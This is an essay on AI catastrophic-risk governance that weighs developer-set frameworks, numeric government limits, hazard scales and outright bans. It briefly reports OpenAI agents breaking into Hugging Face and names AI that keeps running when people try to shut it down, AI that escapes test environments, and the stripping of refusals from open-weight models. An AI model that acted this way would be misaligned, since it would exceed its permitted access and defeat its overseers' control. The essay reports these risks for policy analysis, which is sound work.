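Developers held models back in 2026, which is the best evidence for trusting them. Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release and worked with companies including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft to repair the software flaws the model found. Ball recounts that the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve urgently called bank leaders together after the announcement, though some observers doubted that Mythos was so dangerous. Anthropic's decision was cautious, but the banks and power plant operators whose security it concerned had no vote on it.

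OpenAI faced a similar decision in September. Its *Path to Astra* classed GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level in its framework, for cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later with restrictions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities. Capability thresholds are supposed to lead to restrictions like these. But the release was acceptable only if the restrictions made the remaining risk low enough, and OpenAI alone decided how low it had to be.

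OpenAI then abandoned the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, told a UK parliamentary committee that the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. He offered the decision as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously. Giving up a finished product is costly, so the decision deserves some weight. But a risk tolerance would have to define "enough", and without a definition nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its next model will face the same standard.

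Anthropic moved the other way in February, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed its unilateral pause commitments. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The condition makes some sense, since a pause by one company may do little good if an equally capable rival continues. But like the clauses about rivals in earlier frameworks, it lets competitors' progress affect how much risk the company accepts.

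### Competition between developers

A company that chooses its own risk tolerance faces the commercial consequences. Suppose two developers have equally capable models. One developer's safeguards stop 19 in 20 misuse attempts, and the other's stop 9 in 10. If serious attackers can use either model and all pick the one with weaker safeguards, the yearly risk is 1 in 5,000. The risk would be the same if the careful developer relaxed its safeguards to match its rival's. The careful developer therefore bears the commercial burden of stricter safeguards, perhaps a later release and annoyed customers, without making the public safer. If both had to meet the stricter standard, the risk would fall to 1 in 10,000.

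The example is deliberately extreme. If attackers instead chose between the models at random, the careful developer's efforts would reduce the risk to about 1 in 6,700, so restraint by one company can help. But the developer bears the whole burden of its precautions while the public receives most of the benefit, which gives every company a reason to be less careful than it would like its rivals to be.

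In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to adopt common safety standards and slow frontier development until developers could credibly control their models. *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*, an opinion article in The Tribune, welcomes the appeal but objects to an industry-run standards body, arguing that companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts. The accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to establish standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

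Defenders of developer choice reply that audits and publicity can restrain this pressure. An auditor can expose a company that quietly ignores its own rules to save time, and a published framework lets customers, journalists and employees see when the rules change. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits this reply, because it came within months of the Hugging Face incident, when the company was under intense scrutiny. But publicity did not reverse Anthropic's revision, which the company announced and explained and the press reported. Any audit after the change would have checked the company against the new policy.

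Audits therefore protect much better against a company that breaks its rules than against one that loosens them. Publicity can make loosening embarrassing, but only if outsiders can see how much more risk the new rules allow, and companies seldom publish the figures needed to tell. Requiring developers to state their risk tolerance in comparable terms would make publicity a stronger deterrent while still letting them choose the level. It wouldn't help a careful developer that loses customers to a rival with an openly laxer tolerance.

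## The case for a numeric limit set by government

A legal limit would protect that careful developer, because its rivals would have to meet it too. Supporters' more basic complaint is that the people who could die in an attack made possible by an AI model never agreed to the risk, while the company taking it profits. In The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, accused governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He added that the companies' chief executives want to stop racing but that investors would fire any who stopped alone. Some insiders make the same charge. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives",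 according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

That complaint would justify many kinds of public control, including a regulator who judges each model without stating a level. The case for a number depends on how widely interpretations of a verbal limit can differ. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's framework, for example, concentrates on requests that carry a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The severity is precise but the probability is not. One engineer could read "non-trivial" as 1 in 100 and another as 1 in 100,000, and both would be following the framework.

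Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that has already paid to train a model has a strong incentive to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, and that the company can't make that decision if the limit is fixed in advance. They also argue that a number allows different dangers to be compared in the same unit. If a developer's capability thresholds happened to allow a yearly risk of 1 in 500 from biological attacks and 1 in 50,000 from cyberattacks that would kill as many people, moving safety staff from cyberattacks to biological attacks would probably save lives, but nobody at the company would know. Koessler and colleagues concede that the company could discover this by estimating both risks without any limit, but a limit would also oblige it to act on the estimates.

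A numeric limit also leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, who can look for cheaper or better ones without waiting for officials to rewrite a rule. But officials have to check each company's risk estimate, and perhaps produce their own, because a company that faces a limit has a reason to underestimate its risk. To make underestimating harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that no single assessor could control the total estimate. One assessor would estimate how much a model helps an attacker obtain a pathogen, another how much it helps the attacker release it, and so on.

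Some critics object to any such limit because frontier models are general-purpose tools, like electricity, and their makers can't answer for everything customers do with them. Koessler and colleagues accept the point but think it only narrows the limit's scope. A government could apply the limit to single events that cause very large harm and for which no other company, such as one that built a product on the model, could reasonably take the blame. That would cover the pathogen example but not job losses.

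### Choosing the level

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries had chosen their limits in three ways. Some studied the risks people already accept in ordinary life, such as driving. Most copied a limit from another industry or country. A few, mainly in shipping, compared costs and benefits systematically.

The first method suits AI badly. Drivers choose to travel and benefit from it, whereas the complaint about AI is that the people at risk had no choice. A fairer comparison would be with other risks that one group imposes on another. US nuclear regulators did something similar when they compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor in generating electricity. But it is hard to name an alternative way to do what a frontier model does.

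Copying limits from other industries is easier, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has tried it. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* surveys those limits and concludes that the maximum tolerance for events with at least 1,000 deaths should be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion a year. There is usually also a second, "broadly acceptable" level, about 100 times lower than this maximum. IAPS took the figure of 1,000 deaths from Anthropic's definition of a catastrophic risk at the time, and judged that Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than either range.

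In the pathogen example, the laxest limit, 1 in 10,000, would require the developer's safeguards to stop 95% of misuse attempts instead of 90%. The strictest would allow them to let through only one attempt in 20 million, which amounts to a ban on any model with that ability. Both limits have precedents in other industries, so a government that copies them still has to decide which industry AI should resemble.

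IAPS wants limits on the absolute amount of risk that a model adds, rather than on the percentage by which it raises an existing risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack with 1,000 deaths is already 1 in 1,000, and the chance of such a chemical attack is 1 in 100,000. A rule against raising any risk by more than 10% would let a developer add 1 in 10,000 to the first risk but only 1 in a million to the second, even though both attacks would kill the same number of people.

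Koessler and colleagues think AI may need the third method, because no other industry offers comparable benefits. Shipping regulators estimated aviation's benefit for each death it causes, using companies' revenue to measure benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue is a poor measure for AI, since a scientific discovery may be worth far more to the public than it earns for the company that helped make it. A limit based on revenue would also let a developer whose sales doubled claim twice the risk.

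Whichever method a government uses, a limit on deaths counts all deaths alike unless officials add a rule about who bears the risk. Koessler and colleagues cite US oil and gas facilities, which face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. For AI, the equivalent question may be which countries bear the risk. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that infrastructure damage a rich country could afford might be catastrophic in a poorer one.

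### How a limit would bind a developer

A numeric limit has no effect until a law attaches consequences to it, and the proposals differ more on this than on the case for having a limit. Other industries provide the usual model. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes how government agencies in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation commonly define the acceptable level of risk and require companies to prove that they meet it. Agencies inspect the companies afterwards, and every company of the same kind in a country follows the same rules. Behrens and Özcan want strict thresholds for advanced AI within a similar system. They also observe that such systems have often arrived late. The United States passed its dam safety law in 1978, after several dams had failed, including the Teton Dam two years earlier.

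Russell would bind developers in the same way. He told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he says developers would have to demonstrate that a system is safe before releasing it, as the makers of aeroplanes and medicines must.

Koessler and colleagues want much less for now. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, they say that a risk threshold should "inform" decisions, including where companies set their capability thresholds, but not determine them. A company whose estimate exceeded the limit might only have to notify its board or run further tests. It could even leave a capability threshold unchanged if the model's benefits were large or the company had good reason to distrust the estimate.

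This approach reflects the state of the evidence, but it returns to the company much of the discretion that the number was meant to remove. A developer that wants to release a profitable model can usually cite benefits and reasons for doubt, so the requirement is closer to a duty to explain than to a limit. Koessler and colleagues expect the number to have more influence on decisions as estimates improve, and they want regulators and companies to start practising before then.

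Campos and colleagues propose a framework that would make a limit binding without asking an official to measure a yearly probability directly. It translates the limit into pairs of targets that testers can check. In each pair, a key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model's abilities are, such as by its score on a set of tasks, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Whenever a model reaches a given score, its safeguards must reach a matching level. If they can't, the developer must pause development.

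Suppose the limit for the pathogen example is 1 in 10,000 a year, and experts estimate one serious attempt every five years. If tests show that the model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, the safeguards have to stop 95% of attempts. If the model raises it by five points, the risk without safeguards is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 a year, so they have to stop 99%. An inspector could test both figures in each pair, the increase in the attacker's chance of success and the share of attempts stopped, in a laboratory. The estimate of how often attempts occur is uncertain, but experts would use it only when drawing up the pairs.

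Drawing up the tests is the difficult step. For cyberattacks, Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and revise their answers after seeing those of the others. The experts might identify which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into one of the 500 largest listed US companies by ten percentage points. Those tasks would become the test. A score on it, unlike a score on an ordinary benchmark, would correspond to a stated change in real-world risk.

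Until regulators set the tolerance, Campos and colleagues want companies to state their own and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. They prefer a tolerance that combines a likelihood with a measured severity. Where severity is hard to measure, they would accept the likelihood of a described event, such as no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. This example is a better guide to the format than to a sensible level, because it would allow one such attack every ten years on average. "Damage" could also mean anything from a broken substation to a national blackout.

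Raman and colleagues, at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, offer sample thresholds that refer to increases of "x%" and "y%", leaving governments and other parties to fill in the numbers after consultation. Governments would say how much harm is acceptable, and developers would have to show that their models stay within that limit. In support, they cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. A third party need not be a government, so the survey supports the case against letting developers set the level more strongly than the case for having a regulator do it.

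Their most important proposal is that some limits should apply to a model's risk without safeguards, because in early 2025, when they wrote, users could get round almost all safeguards. In the pathogen example, the developer would then have to compare the limit with the unprotected risk of 1 in 500. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, that risk would be twenty times the limit however good the model's filters were, and the company could comply only by making the model less capable. A government that sets a number would therefore also need to decide whether safeguards count, and that is the larger decision.

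### A limit worked out for one developer

A published limit from another field shows how a regulator might arrive at a figure for a single company. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, has a criterion for large accidents at industrial sites. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated likelihood is above 1 in 5,000 a year. (The match with the residual risk in the pathogen example is a coincidence.)

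A catastrophe with 1,000 deaths is 20 times as large as one with 50. If the acceptable likelihood falls in proportion, the limit drops from 1 in 5,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. Suppose the regulator applies this limit to all frontier AI combined and divides it equally among five developers, the low end of Ball and Ramakrishnan's count of US frontier companies. Each developer's share is then 1 in 500,000 a year. If the regulator divides that share equally among the four risks that the EU Code names, one of which covers biological and other weapons, each developer may add a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million from each.

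The developer in the example has a risk of 1 in 5,000, which is 400 times its limit for weapons. To comply, it would have to let through only one misuse attempt in 4,000 instead of one in ten. But every step in calculating that figure involved a choice, and other choices give very different results.

Scaling in proportion to deaths treats one attack that kills 1,000 people as being as bad as twenty that kill 50 each. Many people think the single attack is worse, because a large disaster can overwhelm hospitals and shake a whole society. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear rule that reflects this view. For accidents that kill 10 × N people, the limit is 1 in 100,000 divided by N squared, so an accident with ten times the deaths has to be 100 times less likely. If the regulator kept the British starting point but used the Dutch squared scaling, the limit for all frontier AI would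 be 1 in 2 million, and each developer's limit for each risk would be 1 in 40 million. Under the full Dutch rule, N is 100 for an event with 1,000 deaths, so the limit for the industry would be 1 in a billion.

A regulator could also argue for no scaling at all, since the British criterion already covers accidents with 50 deaths "or more".

Dividing one limit among all frontier AI developers treats the whole industry as a single site. This is a strict choice, since Britain applies its criterion separately to each of its many sites. Defenders could reply that a factory endangers its neighbours, whereas an engineered pathogen could reach anybody. Sharing one limit also means that each new developer reduces the others' allowances. With ten developers, each would get 1 in 4 million per risk. If the regulator did not adjust the allowances and twenty developers each used the original 1 in 2 million,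 the industry's total would rise to 1 in 25,000, four times the intended limit. A US regulator would also have to decide whether to reserve part of the limit for Chinese developers, over whom it has no power.

Dividing the total risk limit equally among developers makes sense only if their risks add up, and whether they do depends on the attackers. If the same few attackers would use whichever model had the weakest safeguards, five developers would not create five times the danger of one, and limiting each to a fifth of the total would be too strict.

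The division among types of risk is easier to reverse. The US Federal Aviation Administration once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: flying debris, toxic gas and the blast. In 2016, according to Koessler and colleagues, it replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same total as before. A similar change here would give each developer a single limit of 1 in 500,000. A company whose models were useless to hackers could then accept more biological risk. Separate limits have an advantage for the state, because different departments hold the information about different threats.

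Finally, the calculation leaves out AI's benefits. A government that expected frontier models to speed up medical progress might accept ten or even a hundred times as much risk from them as from a chemical works. Raman and colleagues say that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, which seems to rule this out. But Koessler and colleagues distinguish between defining a limit and applying it. Officials should always consider benefits when they choose the number. After that, a developer can't exceed the limit by arguing that its model is especially useful.

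The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Yearly limit for all frontier AI, 1,000 deaths | Yearly limit per developer and risk type | Misuse attempts that the pathogen example's safeguards may let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| No scaling for the number of deaths | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Limit falls with the square of deaths | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 80,000 |
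| Dutch nuclear rule replaces the British criterion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 40 million |
| Ten developers instead of five | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| Each developer counts as a separate site | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 800 |
| Tenfold credit for benefits | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Hundredfold credit for benefits | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40 |

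The strictest limit for one developer is a million times lower than the laxest. A sceptic could fairly say that officials with such a wide range to choose from will pick the answer they want and then find assumptions to justify it. Still, all eight rows reject the developer's present safeguards, which let through one attempt in ten. Anyone defending those safeguards by this method would need a 400-fold credit for benefits, and would have to say so in public. SB 53, which uses the word "material", doesn't require anyone to make that argument.

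### Whether a limit invites developers to use all of it

Developers may treat a published limit as permission to take more risk. Suppose a cautious developer adds a 1 in 10 million yearly risk of catastrophe, and the government sets the limit at 1 in 2 million. The company could drop some of its safeguards, increase its risk fivefold and tell critics that it meets the national standard.

Older industries deal with this by setting two risk levels. An activity may not go ahead if its risk is above the upper level. If the risk is between the two, the company must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", as British safety law requires. The company need do nothing more if the risk is below the lower level. If AI regulators adopted 1 in 2 million as the upper level and set the lower one 100 times lower, the gap IAPS found elsewhere, the duty to reduce risk would end at 1 in 200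 million, so the cautious developer at 1 in 10 million would still be under that duty.

How much the duty would require depends largely on where the upper level is set. Suppose a filter costs $1 million a year and halves the risk of an attack that would kill 1,000 people. If the yearly risk is 1 in 5,000, the filter saves an average of 0.1 lives a year, at $10 million per life, a cost that governments often accept in other safety rules. If the risk is 1 in 2.5 million, it saves 0.0002 lives a year, at $5 billion per life, and a regulator who went by average deaths could hardly call it reasonable. The second level therefore does most to prevent complacency when the limit is lax. When the limit is very strict, the second level may require little, but there is also less risk left to remove.

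The duty also has drawbacks. Koessler and colleagues report criticism that the British rule is vague, encourages excessive caution and discourages innovation. Someone also has to judge when a cost is grossly disproportionate, which brings back the case-by-case judgement that a numeric limit was supposed to reduce.

The objection is weaker when a limit is compared with current law. A developer in California may already take any level of risk that its own framework allows. A limit of 1 in 2 million would not loosen the rules for companies whose risk is above it, and companies below it would still have their current reasons to be careful, such as their reputation and the fear of lawsuits. The limit could make a cautious company less careful only if that company had been cautious because it didn't know how much risk the public would tolerate.

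### Where extinction belongs on the scale

Limits for industrial accidents only cover death tolls that engineers can imagine. Some AI researchers fear that AI could kill everyone, and the methods above give absurd or contradictory results when applied to that outcome.

In a 2025 press interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell reasons that if society accepts a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, it should accept a chance of extinction of between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. His limit for extinction is therefore only 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for a meltdown. Scaling the British criterion in proportion to deaths would give a far stricter limit of 1 in 800 billion a year, because eight billion deaths are 160 million times as many as the 50 in the criterion. If the limit fell with the square of the number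 of deaths, it would be too small to be of practical use.

Even this assumes that extinction is as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. The mathematician Timothy Gowers counts it that way when he explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute. He calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% saves more than eight million lives on average (*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, 2026). Others would include everyone who might have been born. Sebastian Benthall defines risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is, and he notes that the exposure could then be all human life until the sun burns out (*the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, 2026). He is sceptical of the whole debate, because he thinks that more ordinary harms are far likelier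 and that talk of "similarly bad outcomes" is too imprecise to be useful. If a government counted all those future lives, almost any probability of extinction above zero would be too high for it to let a developer accept.

One reply from supporters of a numeric limit is that a government need not put a value on extinction. For harms of uncertain severity, Campos and colleagues suggest a format that needs only a description of the event and a likelihood. A government could use it to limit the yearly chance that people permanently lose control of an AI system, without deciding how many deaths that loss equals. It would still have to pick the likelihood, but it could do so directly and defend the choice as a judgement.

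Russell replies that the exact limit makes no difference at present. The same interview gives estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI by Dario Amodei of Anthropic (25%), Sundar Pichai of Google (10%) and Elon Musk (20%). If such figures are even roughly right, the risk is too high by any of these standards. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), Russell said that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

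His multiple is unreliable because it compares a yearly limit with a probability that covers the whole future of the technology. In the earlier interview he put the excess at between 100,000 and a million times. Spreading a 20% chance evenly over twenty years gives about 1% a year, which is a million times his laxer limit. His nuclear benchmark is also stricter than some actual rules. Behrens and Özcan report that US operators must keep the yearly likelihood of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000, and French operators below 1 in 100,000. If the limit for extinction were only 100 times stricter than the American one, or 1 in a million a year, a 1% yearly risk would still be 10,000 times too high. The argument therefore holds despite its loose arithmetic, as long as the estimates deserve any trust, but they are personal guesses that nobody has derived from tests of a model.

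They also describe AI development as a whole, while a limit has to apply to individual decisions. A developer could agree that the industry carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction and still argue that its own release adds almost nothing, which is the moving-baseline problem that Ziosi and colleagues raised. To prevent many such releases from adding up to an unacceptable risk, the regulator would have to cap the total risk from all developers, as in the worked example, and decide how much of that total each new model uses up.

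## The case for public hazard levels and forbidden outcomes without a number

A cap on total risk requires estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. A middle position between numeric limits and developer choice tries to do without them. Elected authorities would decide which harms are unacceptable and which safeguards to require, without stating a probability. They could use a hazard scale, which sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are and sets safeguards for each level. They could also draw red lines, which forbid an outcome or a class of system altogether.

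Companies' own frameworks already contain most of the parts of a public hazard scale. The EU Code requires developers to sort risks into tiers, so the Commission could create much of that scale by writing the tiers itself.

In the pathogen example, a parliament might ban companies from releasing a model that gives an amateur substantial help with making a pathogen unless the model's safeguards pass a specified test. Voters can understand and argue about that rule more easily than a risk limit of 1 in 2 million a year. Inspectors can check compliance in a laboratory, and a careful developer's rivals would have to follow the rule too.

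### The House of Commons committee

Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has made the clearest call for politicians to take over the decision. *Guardrails for growth*, which the House of Commons published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee, whose members come from three parties, says that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Ministers can reject the committee's recommendations.

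Developers assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the evidence showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Two companies could therefore give the same assurance but mean different things by it.

According to SCL's account of the recommendations, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, would supply technical evidence. A new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the limits and could pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment and suspend services. The committee also wants companies and the public to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them. For example, if AISI's scientists estimated the pathogen model's risk at 1 in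 5,000, a minister would have to defend any decision to accept it.

The committee is firmer about who should set the limits than about what form they should take. Its summary gives no figure and doesn't specify whether ministers should express their limits as probabilities. Ministers could use a number, a hazard scale or a list of forbidden harms.

It also calls for stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse. The main case is open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can strip out such a model's refusals and run it without the company's filters, so in the pathogen example the risk would be closer to the unprotected 1 in 500 than to 1 in 5,000. A hazard scale could account for this by placing an open-weight model one level higher than a closed model with the same abilities.

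### Which part of the government would decide

Responsibility for setting risk levels can be split between government departments. The UK government was asked in Parliament whether it had defined a level of dangerous capability, for example in biological weapons, that would trigger action. Kanishka Narayan gave a written answer in January for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He said that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence manage weapons risks between them, including the thresholds for harm. His own department does not set capability thresholds in areas that other departments are responsible for. He did not say whether the other four had set any.

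AISI, whose officials test whether a model can help with pathogens, is part of Narayan's department. Four other departments, not Narayan's, share the decision about how much help is too much. Involving them makes sense because the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence know more about who might attempt an attack. But a scale that covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would need one minister in charge or a standing agreement among several.

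Choosing which harms to cover is also hard. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a government struggling to agree on which risks to regulate. Parliament's committees emphasise different ones. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for a law that classifies AI systems by risk level and puts heavier duties on the higher levels. It would ban some uses outright, such as subliminal techniques, and consult the public on the details, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. But the committee's main concerns are discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, and a model that helps with pathogens might rank low on a scale built around them.

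Twelve days after the Commons report, Prime Minister Andy Burnham answered questions on the subject from the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, who published the transcript as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham offered four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks, independent verification, and AI as a force for good. Byrne told him that they echoed the report, and on transparency and verification they do. But none of them settles who decides how much risk is acceptable, which is the report's first gap.

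10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* quotes Burnham as saying that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". This red line is as clear as any in the debate, but it doesn't specify how sure a developer has to be that its model will stay under control. No test can prove that a model will never escape control, so a regulator enforcing the principle would have to decide what evidence is good enough, and therefore how much risk to tolerate. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It could at least settle which department makes such decisions.

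### Standards from an American agency

In the United States, Senator Maria Cantwell would give much of the task to technical experts. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reports that her October 2026 framework would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write risk-based standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The dangers it names are cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and agents that escape secure test environments. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would verify that developers meet the federal safeguards before release.

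Politicians would name the harms and NIST would choose the safeguards. NIST has the expertise to judge whether a filter works, but whether the filter should stop 90% or 99% of misuse attempts is partly a question about values. An unelected agency would answer that question in a technical document that few voters will read. Congress could keep more of the decision by writing the hazard levels into law and leaving only the test methods to NIST, although the levels would then be harder to revise. It is also unclear from MeriTalk's account who could stop the release of a model that failed its audit.

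Cantwell was the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee when she published the framework, and her party has since won majorities in Congress. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects pressure for laws on frontier models but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. A rival bill, Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, already has Republican and Democratic sponsors. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This limit also has no number, and one official would apply it to one model at a time.

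### How biosafety levels work

A hazard scale replaces some of that discretion with rules written in advance. The usual model is the biosafety levels that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health maintain for laboratories. The levels run from 1 to 4, and each sets out the precautions for handling a class of microbes.

Level 1 covers well-understood microbes not known to cause disease in healthy adults and requires only ordinary good practice and basic protective equipment. Level 2 covers moderate hazards. It adds restricted access, warning signs, precautions with needles and blades, and enclosed cabinets for work that could send droplets into the air, according to the website *AI Governance & Regulatory Compliance Resource*. Level 3 covers microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them, such as the bacterium that causes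 tuberculosis, and requires air to flow into the laboratory rather than out of it. At Level 4, which includes the Ebola virus, staff work in sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply.

Specialists assign a microbe a hazard level based on how it spreads, how badly it harms people and whether treatments exist. A laboratory manager can then look up the level and build what it requires without calculating the chance that the microbe will escape. Two laboratories that handle the same microbe start from the same precautions, whatever their directors think about risk.

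Anthropic modeled the AI Safety Levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy on laboratory biosafety levels, requiring stricter safeguards as models became more capable. In the middle position, a public authority would write such a scale for every developer. But biosafety is an imperfect guide to AI. A laboratory usually knows in advance which microbe it will receive, while a developer learns what a model can do only by testing it during and after training. The precautions for the next level therefore have to be ready before anyone knows whether the model needs them. Laboratories also keep dangerous microbes away from the public, whereas a developer usually wants millions of people to use its model.

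### The tolerance inside a hazard scale

A hazard scale measures something that nobody can observe directly. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* makes this point about Anthropic's levels, which use tests of a model's abilities as a proxy for catastrophic risk. Such a proxy can be poor. Suppose a government adopted the four levels below for the pathogen example, again with one serious attempt every five years. The last column shows the risk that each level would permit.

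| Level | How much the model raises an attacker's chance of success | Misuse attempts the safeguards must stop | Highest yearly risk the level permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 1 percentage point | None | Almost 1 in 500 |
| 2 | 1 to 5 points | 90% | Almost 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 5 to 25 points | 99% | Almost 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 25 points or more | 99.9% | 1 in 5,000 |

The scale permits the most risk at Level 1, which sounds the safest, although making safeguards ten times stricter at each step looks cautious. Each level also treats quite different models alike. At the bottom of Level 3, a model adds a risk of 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a year, and at the top it adds almost five times as much. A developer whose model scores 5.1 points has to make its safeguards ten times stricter than those of a rival whose model scores 4.9, so it has a strong reason to look for a test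 that gives a lower score.

Officials could remove most of the unevenness by moving the boundaries. If they wanted no level to permit more than 1 in 5,000 a year, they would set the boundaries at 0.1, 1 and 10 percentage points. But they would have to pick a number and estimate how often people attempt attacks to find those boundaries, and the middle position was supposed to avoid both steps. They would also need tests that can detect a change of a tenth of a percentage point, and tests probably can't be that precise.

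Levels can't be added together either, so the scale doesn't cap the total risk from many models. Biosafety levels have the same limitation, because they specify what each laboratory needs but not how many laboratories a country should have. A Level 3 for cyberattacks may also involve more or less risk than a Level 3 for biological weapons, and comparing them would require estimating both.

A public scale would be no worse than the companies' current thresholds, which have the same defects and differ from one company to the next. A government is also better placed to correct these defects. If its intelligence agencies learn that attacks are becoming more frequent, it can raise the requirements for every developer at once. It could also publish its best estimate of the risk that each level permits without making that estimate legally binding. Developers would still have a rule they can follow,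 and the public could see roughly how much risk ministers had accepted.

### Red lines as a tolerance of zero

For some systems, a government might decide that no safeguards are good enough. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. A developer couldn't win permission to release superintelligence by promising large benefits or estimating that the risk is low.

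A ban makes most sense where people fear extinction, because the methods used to set limits for industrial accidents don't work for extinction. Its supporters don't need to put a value on humanity's survival or trust anyone's forecast. But under a ban, society gives up whatever a safe superintelligence could have done, including any medical advances. Somebody who puts the risk at 1 in a billion would find that loss hard to justify, so the case for a ban still depends on a rough belief that the danger is large or that nobody can show it to be small.

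A limit of zero also needs a definition of what it covers. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban might cover systems that already exist. AISI has told Burnham that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If a system had to meet every criterion, the ban might cover nothing yet built, and a developer could release a system that met all but one.

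Even a clear boundary would leave some risk, because testers make mistakes. Suppose developers submit one model a year that is over the boundary, and the tests miss one such model in twenty. The regulator would then let a forbidden model through about once every twenty years. Legislators could make the ban safer by setting the boundary well below the abilities they fear, but they would then forbid more harmless models.

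Other politicians favour different bans. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed would also ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable ones. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of it until federal guardrails are in place. His bill would also make it a crime to deploy AI that destroys civilian populations. Because that offence depends on the outcome rather than the risk, a developer that took a 1 in 100 chance of such a disaster would be guilty only if it happened.

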